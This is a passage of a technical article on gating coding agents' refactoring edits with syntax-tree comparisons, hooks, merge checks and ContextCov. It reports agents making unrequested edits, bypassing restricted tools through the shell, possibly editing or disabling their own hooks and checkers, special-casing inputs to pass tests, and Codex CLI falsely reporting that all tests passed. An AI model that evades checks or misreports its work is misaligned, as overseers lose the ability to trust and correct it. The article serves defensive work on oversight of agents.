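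The averages include several faults unrelated to changing code. About 43% of the improvement for smolagents came from one measure, whether the agent read the right files. The columns for changed bodies and docstrings are better evidence about unrequested edits. With CODE-KIT, these changes almost disappeared in smolagents but fell by only about a third in OpenHands.

CODE-KIT's tools also limit only where an edit takes place. The tool that replaces a function's body leaves the rest of the file alone, but an agent could still use it to change `>` to `>=`. To move a function, the agent receives its text and has to write it into the new file, where the agent can introduce a mistake. A tool that copied the text directly would remove that risk.

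### General tools that remain available

According to Do and colleagues, faults probably remained in OpenHands because the agent could bypass the new tools with its ordinary file editor and shell, which stayed available. In smolagents, the selecting model could leave out the general file-editing tool. The two agents differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that access to the editor caused the difference.

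The shell is especially hard to restrict. An agent without a file editor can still run `sed -i 's/> 0/>= 0/' billing.py`, which replaces text in a file, or a short Python script that does the same. The agent also needs to run the project's tests, and a test is a program that can write to files.

The study also tested Progent, a system that enforces rules on the agent's tool calls instead of asking the agent to follow them. For tasks that involved writing a function, the researchers set it to allow changes only to the target file. OpenHands still made unrequested changes to a function's body or docstring in 13.4% of all tasks. The permissions applied to whole files, so the agent could change anything inside a file it was allowed to edit.

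A gate can handle edits made outside the refactoring tool without removing the agent's shell access. The tool records each operation, such as "rename `_check` to `_require_nonnegative`". When the agent finishes, the gate repeats these operations on a clean copy of the original code and compares the result with the agent's version. Any difference comes from an edit made outside the tool, and the gate can apply its other checks to it.

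This also works for an agent that made a rename with a text editor. The gate performs the same rename with a refactoring engine and compares the result with the agent's. If they match, the claim "rename only" is true, barring bugs in the engine and references it cannot see. If the agent also updated the name in a few comments, the check for comments-only changes can cover the remaining differences.

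### What the agent can no longer do

Engines restricted to safe changes support only some of the changes that people want. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactorings, cites earlier research that found existing engines did not support 61 of 100 known types of refactoring. An ordinary engine offers only one of the five edits to `totals`, the renaming of `_check`. The faster algorithm requires new code, and someone has to check that code by other means.

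Engines also reject or fail to make many changes of the kinds they support. In the 2025 study by Oliveira and colleagues, Rope failed in 138 of 174 attempts to move a method or field and in 50 of 150 attempts to inline a method. Rejecting a change is better than making a faulty edit, but an agent with no other tools then cannot finish the task.

In the CODE-KIT results, the effect depends on how well the tools fit the task. When smolagents had all five tools, it failed 53% of its tasks, up from 32%. With a suitable selection of tools and rules, the failure rate fell to 24%. These differences are large, but small ones are unreliable because the language model that judged the failures agreed with human annotators in only 72% of a sample.

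The restriction hardly hinders an agent asked to add comments, because the agent can still read the code and write prose. If `balance > 0` looks wrong, the agent can report this to the user instead of quietly changing it.

Larger refactorings need a mixture of tools. The agent can make the renames and moves through a refactoring engine and save them in separate commits, then use an ordinary editor for the parts that require new code. Only those parts then need review, proof or testing. If a refactoring renames a function across eighty files and rewrites the function itself, only the file that defines the function needs close attention.

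## Where the check runs and what it covers

A sound comparison of two files can guarantee that a task preserved behavior only if the gate applies it to everything the agent changed and the agent cannot alter the comparison. Suppose the agent in the invoice example adds only comments to the invoice file, but also edits a settings file so that customers get 14 days to pay instead of 30. The invoice file passes the check, but the company now sends different invoices.

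### Before an edit, after an edit, or before merging

Checks that run while the agent works usually rely on hooks. *YUL* (2026), a paper on software supply-chain security for coding agents, describes hooks as commands that an agent's software runs at fixed points in its loop, whether or not the model would have called them.

A hook that runs before a tool call can block it. The agent then receives the hook's message instead of the tool's result, and can try again. For a comments-only task, the hook can compare syntax trees and block a change to a condition such as `balance > 0` before it reaches the disk. This works for file editor calls because they contain the new text. For a shell command such as `python tidy.py`, the hook receives only the command and can't reliably determine which files the command will change.

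Blocking individual edits also gets in the way of refactoring. An agent that renames `_check` with a text editor changes the definition first and the calls afterwards, so the program doesn't work in between. A hook that required working code at every step would block the first edit.

A hook that runs after an edit can check the file on disk. It runs too late to block the edit, but it can report a problem for the agent to fix. In Claude Code, a hook can also run when the agent finishes its turn and send it back to work if a check fails. This suits a refactoring better, because the code may be broken between edits but should work again by the end of the turn.

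Hooks can fail without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a tool call normally goes ahead if the hook that should check it crashes, can't start or times out. A script has to return exit code 2 to block the call. The comparison tool `astdiff` returns 1 when two trees differ, so a hook that passed this code on unchanged would let the edit through. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes such failures block the call, but it has no effect on hooks that run at the end of a turn.

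A check before merging covers the finished change, whichever tools the agent used. On GitHub, a project can require status checks, such as a build or a comparison of syntax trees, to succeed before anyone merges a pull request. However, a skipped job counts as a success even if the project requires it, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* says that a job may be skipped because an earlier job failed, and may then not block the merge. The job that runs the check should therefore run on every pull request, without conditions.

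| When the check runs | What it can block | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each edit | One edit, before it reaches the file | A short delay on every edit, and false alarms halfway through a larger change | Edits made through shell commands |
| After each edit | Further work until the agent repairs the file | A short delay and frequent interruptions | Files that the hook doesn't examine |
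| Before merging | The whole change | A complete build and test run, with late feedback to the agent | Anything the agent did outside the repository |

A team that can set up only one of these checks should choose the one that runs before merging. Earlier checks save time by catching mistakes while the agent is still working on the file.

### What a source-file check leaves out

A repository contains much more than source code, and many of its other files affect what the program does.

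| Change | How it can alter behavior | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | Adding Python's `-O` option removes `assert` statements | Build both versions and compare the results |
| Dependency lock file, which records exact library versions | A newer library rounds amounts differently | Require an identical file |
| Configuration | The payment period changes from 30 days to 14 | Parse both versions and compare the values |
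| Generated code | The agent edits the output but not the file it comes from | Generate the code again and compare |
| Binary file | A new invoice template lacks the bank details | Require identical bytes |
| File permissions | A script that runs every night can no longer start | Compare the permissions |
| New file | The test tool pytest automatically loads a new `conftest.py`, which can change how tests run | Refuse it or show it to a reviewer |
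| Action outside the repository | The agent deletes customer records from a database | Restrict network access and passwords |

Agents often edit configuration files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 8,031 of 33,596 pull requests by agents (about 24%) changed files in YAML, a format many projects use for configuration. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that agents also tidy build files, for example by removing unused dependencies. Removing a dependency that only looks unused can break a program that loads it by name while running.

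Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 agent-authored pull requests, so a project can have a person review every new dependency.

A check that skips test files would also miss much of what agents write. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers on one benchmark, but only 1.09 times as many outside the test files.

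The gate therefore needs a rule for files it doesn't understand:

```text
for each path that differs between the old and new commits:
    if the file is new, deleted or renamed, or its permissions changed: refuse
    if no checker exists for this kind of file: refuse
    run the checker, and refuse unless it passes
```

After a refusal, the agent can undo the change or a person can review it. An agent asked only to add comments should rarely trigger the first two refusals. They will be common in a larger refactoring, and a team can reduce them by adding checkers for the files its agents edit most.

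The gate should compile the list of changed files itself. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes a system where an agent inserts decoys into a project's code and a separate service applies the agent's patch to a private, untouched copy of the project. One of the service's checks rejects the patch unless the files that changed exactly match the files the agent declared.

Comparing commits cannot show what an agent did outside the repository. When Do and colleagues asked Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run or test a function, it made unnecessary changes to its environment, such as installing packages, in 28% of the tasks. After such changes, a program may work only on the agent's machine, so the check should build and test it on a fresh one.

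For external services, a filter has to sit between the agent and the network. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, such a filter blocked all 11 forbidden requests, which agents made in 5 of 90 steps. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused three of them.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the checker can make it accept everything. More often, an agent trying to fix a failing build might add the file causing the failure to a list of exceptions. The agent should therefore not have write access to the checker's code or settings.

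The old version needs the same protection. If the agent commits its work before `astdiff` runs with its default settings, the tool compares the new version with itself and passes any change. The gate should record the starting commit's identifier before the agent begins and take the old code, tests and recorded outputs from that commit.

Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file inside the project and normally picks up edits to that file automatically, so an agent with write access could remove its own hook. Project and user settings can't disable hooks that administrators define in managed settings. But if a managed hook runs a script stored in the repository, the agent can still edit the script.

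On GitHub, anyone with write permission can set the result of any status check, so an agent with that permission could mark a check as passed without running it. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes several defenses. A project can accept a check's result only from one named application, require the owners of certain files to approve changes to them, and let only administrators change the rules. On some plans, private projects can also block any push that changes chosen paths.

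The file that defines the gate's job needs protection too. GitHub normally runs a pull request's jobs as defined in the request itself, so an agent could edit the job that checks its work. The trigger `pull_request_target` prevents this by using a definition from outside the request. Since December 8, 2025, that definition has come from the project's default branch, according to RunsOn, a company that provides machines for such jobs. Attackers have exploited this trigger because its jobs can have access to passwords, so it suits a job that parses the new code without running it.

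Results should also come from records that the agent can't change. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI worked with a page of coding rules, one of which clashed with its tasks. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the researcher's hidden tests passed. The agent's own tests had passed, so reading its test results would not have revealed the problem. The 11 steps came from four small repositories, so they don't give a general rate.

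### ContextCov

Many projects already have written rules for agents, such as "Never use `npm run compile`". Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, presents a tool that turns these rules into checks:

1. It splits the instruction file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" then applies only to backend tests.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a complete statement and sorts it by the kind of check it needs.
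3. A coding agent writes each check as a short Python program, which developers can read and edit before using it.

ContextCov turns rules about code into queries on syntax trees, and rules about architecture into checks on a graph of which files import which others. For rules about commands, it puts a small program named after the real one, such as `npm`, earlier in the shell's search path. This program examines the command and either blocks it or passes it to the real program. If a rule requires judgment, a language model reviews the change, but it can only issue a warning.

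Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, using GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. The projects had no instruction files from the time of these tasks, so a model wrote them from existing guidelines and settings. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the final patches broke none of the rules, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the written instructions and 50.3% when a second model criticized its patches.

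These figures favor ContextCov, because its own checks determined whether a patch complied, and only its agent had received their error messages. The 50.3% is also doubtful, because the paper gives the same count, 151 of 300, for the patches that the critic approved, so the two results may have been confused. The benchmark's own tests are better evidence. They passed for 57.3% of tasks with ContextCov and 53.0% with instructions alone. ContextCov increased the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds.

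The main risk is that a generated check misstates the rule. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks reported in the projects' existing code, and judged 82.8% of them correct and the rest false alarms. The review could not measure how many violations the checks missed. Sharma chose strict readings of ambiguous rules, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project.

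When a check is used as a gate, interpreting the instruction too loosely is worse than interpreting it too strictly. If a model turned "Do not change what the billing code does" into "Do not change the parameters of billing functions", a patch that altered an invoice condition would pass. Testing the check may not reveal the mistake. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a model-written check that accepted a correct patch and rejected an incorrect and an empty one, but none of the successful test patches involved its rule about file names. A person should compare each generated check with the original instruction.

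ContextCov also assumes that the agent is not trying to evade it. An agent that runs `npm` by its full path, for example, bypasses the search path and so also the check.

### What happens when an agent keeps trying

If a gate's check is imperfect, every retry gives a wrong change another chance to get through, as with a fallible model judge.

In the fuzzing study by Dristi and Dwyer, 5.7% of the refactorings changed behavior but passed the existing tests, and 20.7% changed behavior and failed. Assume again that all the equivalent ones pass, and also that every new attempt has the same chances, regardless of earlier ones. If w is the chance of a wrong pass and r the chance of a rejection, the share of tasks that end with an accepted wrong change is

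w + wr + wr² + … = w / (1 − r) = 0.057 / 0.793 ≈ 0.072

| Attempts allowed | Correct change accepted | Wrong change accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 5.7% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 88.8% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 92.0% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| No limit | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0% |

In this example, retrying adds far more correct changes than wrong ones. But real tasks differ in difficulty, and the hard ones need the most attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Each attempt at an easy task has a 90% chance of producing a correct change that passes the check and a 2% chance of producing a wrong change that passes. For hard tasks, the chances are 20% and 10%. After one attempt, 6% of all tasks have an accepted wrong change. If the agent retries until a change passes, the share is 2/92 for easy tasks and 10/30 for hard ones, or about 18% overall.

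Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this effect in programming exercises. They let models of that time retry each exercise until a program passed a small set of tests, then checked that program with a much larger set. Exercises that needed more attempts tended to produce more programs that passed the small set but were wrong. When the harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

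Agents normally receive feedback, so their attempts are not independent. If the gate reports that the two versions differ for a balance of zero, the agent can correct the condition. But it may instead add a special case for that input and leave the underlying mistake in place, so that the next version passes the same tests while still being wrong.

To limit this, the gate can give the agent a counterexample but use new inputs for the next comparison. It should also cap the number of attempts and show the reviewer how many the agent needed, because a change that took many attempts deserves a closer look.

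### One pull request, step by step

Suppose an agent opens a pull request titled "Tidy billing code, no functional change". The pull request adds comments to `customers.py` and `letters.py`. In `billing.py`, it renames `_check` to `_require_nonnegative` and rewrites `totals` as a single pass. It updates the name in `export.py` and `test_billing.py`, and the lock file now lists a newer version of a library.

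The gate runs on a separate machine and starts with the cheapest check:

1. **List the changed files (under a second).** The gate compares the request with the recorded starting commit. It has no checker for a changed lock file, so it refuses the request. The agent restores the file and submits the request again.
2. **Check for comments-only changes (under a second).** `customers.py` and `letters.py` pass and need no further checks.
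3. **Repeat the rename (seconds).** A refactoring engine renames `_check` in a clean copy of the old code. The result matches the agent's versions of `export.py` and `test_billing.py`. In `billing.py`, only `totals` still differs. A search for the old name also finds `validator = "billing._check"` in a settings file that the agent overlooked. The agent corrects that line, but the gate has no checker for this file either, so it marks the line for a reviewer.
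4. **Run the old tests (seconds to minutes).** The gate updates the function's name in the old tests and runs them on the new code. They pass.
5. **Try a proof (one minute at most).** The equivalence checker can't match the single pass with the old nested loops, so it returns "unknown" for `totals`.
6. **Compare outputs (minutes).** The gate runs both versions of `totals` on 10,000 generated lists. The totals, key order and types of error are the same each time.

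In a C project, the gate could compare the compiled code before running the tests.

The reviewer now has to decide on two changes instead of reading six files. The corrected settings line is easy to confirm. For `totals`, the gate found no difference on lists, but it hasn't proved that the behavior is unchanged or tested other kinds of input. The reviewer reads the function and its three callers, sees that all of them pass lists, and approves the change.

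That approval is valid only if there are no callers beyond those three. Before the merge, a colleague might add a fourth that passes a generator, and the old and new versions return different totals for a generator. GitHub can require the agent's branch to include the latest main code before merging, and can cancel the approval when that code changes. The gate then runs again on the updated commit, and the reviewer has to look at the new caller.
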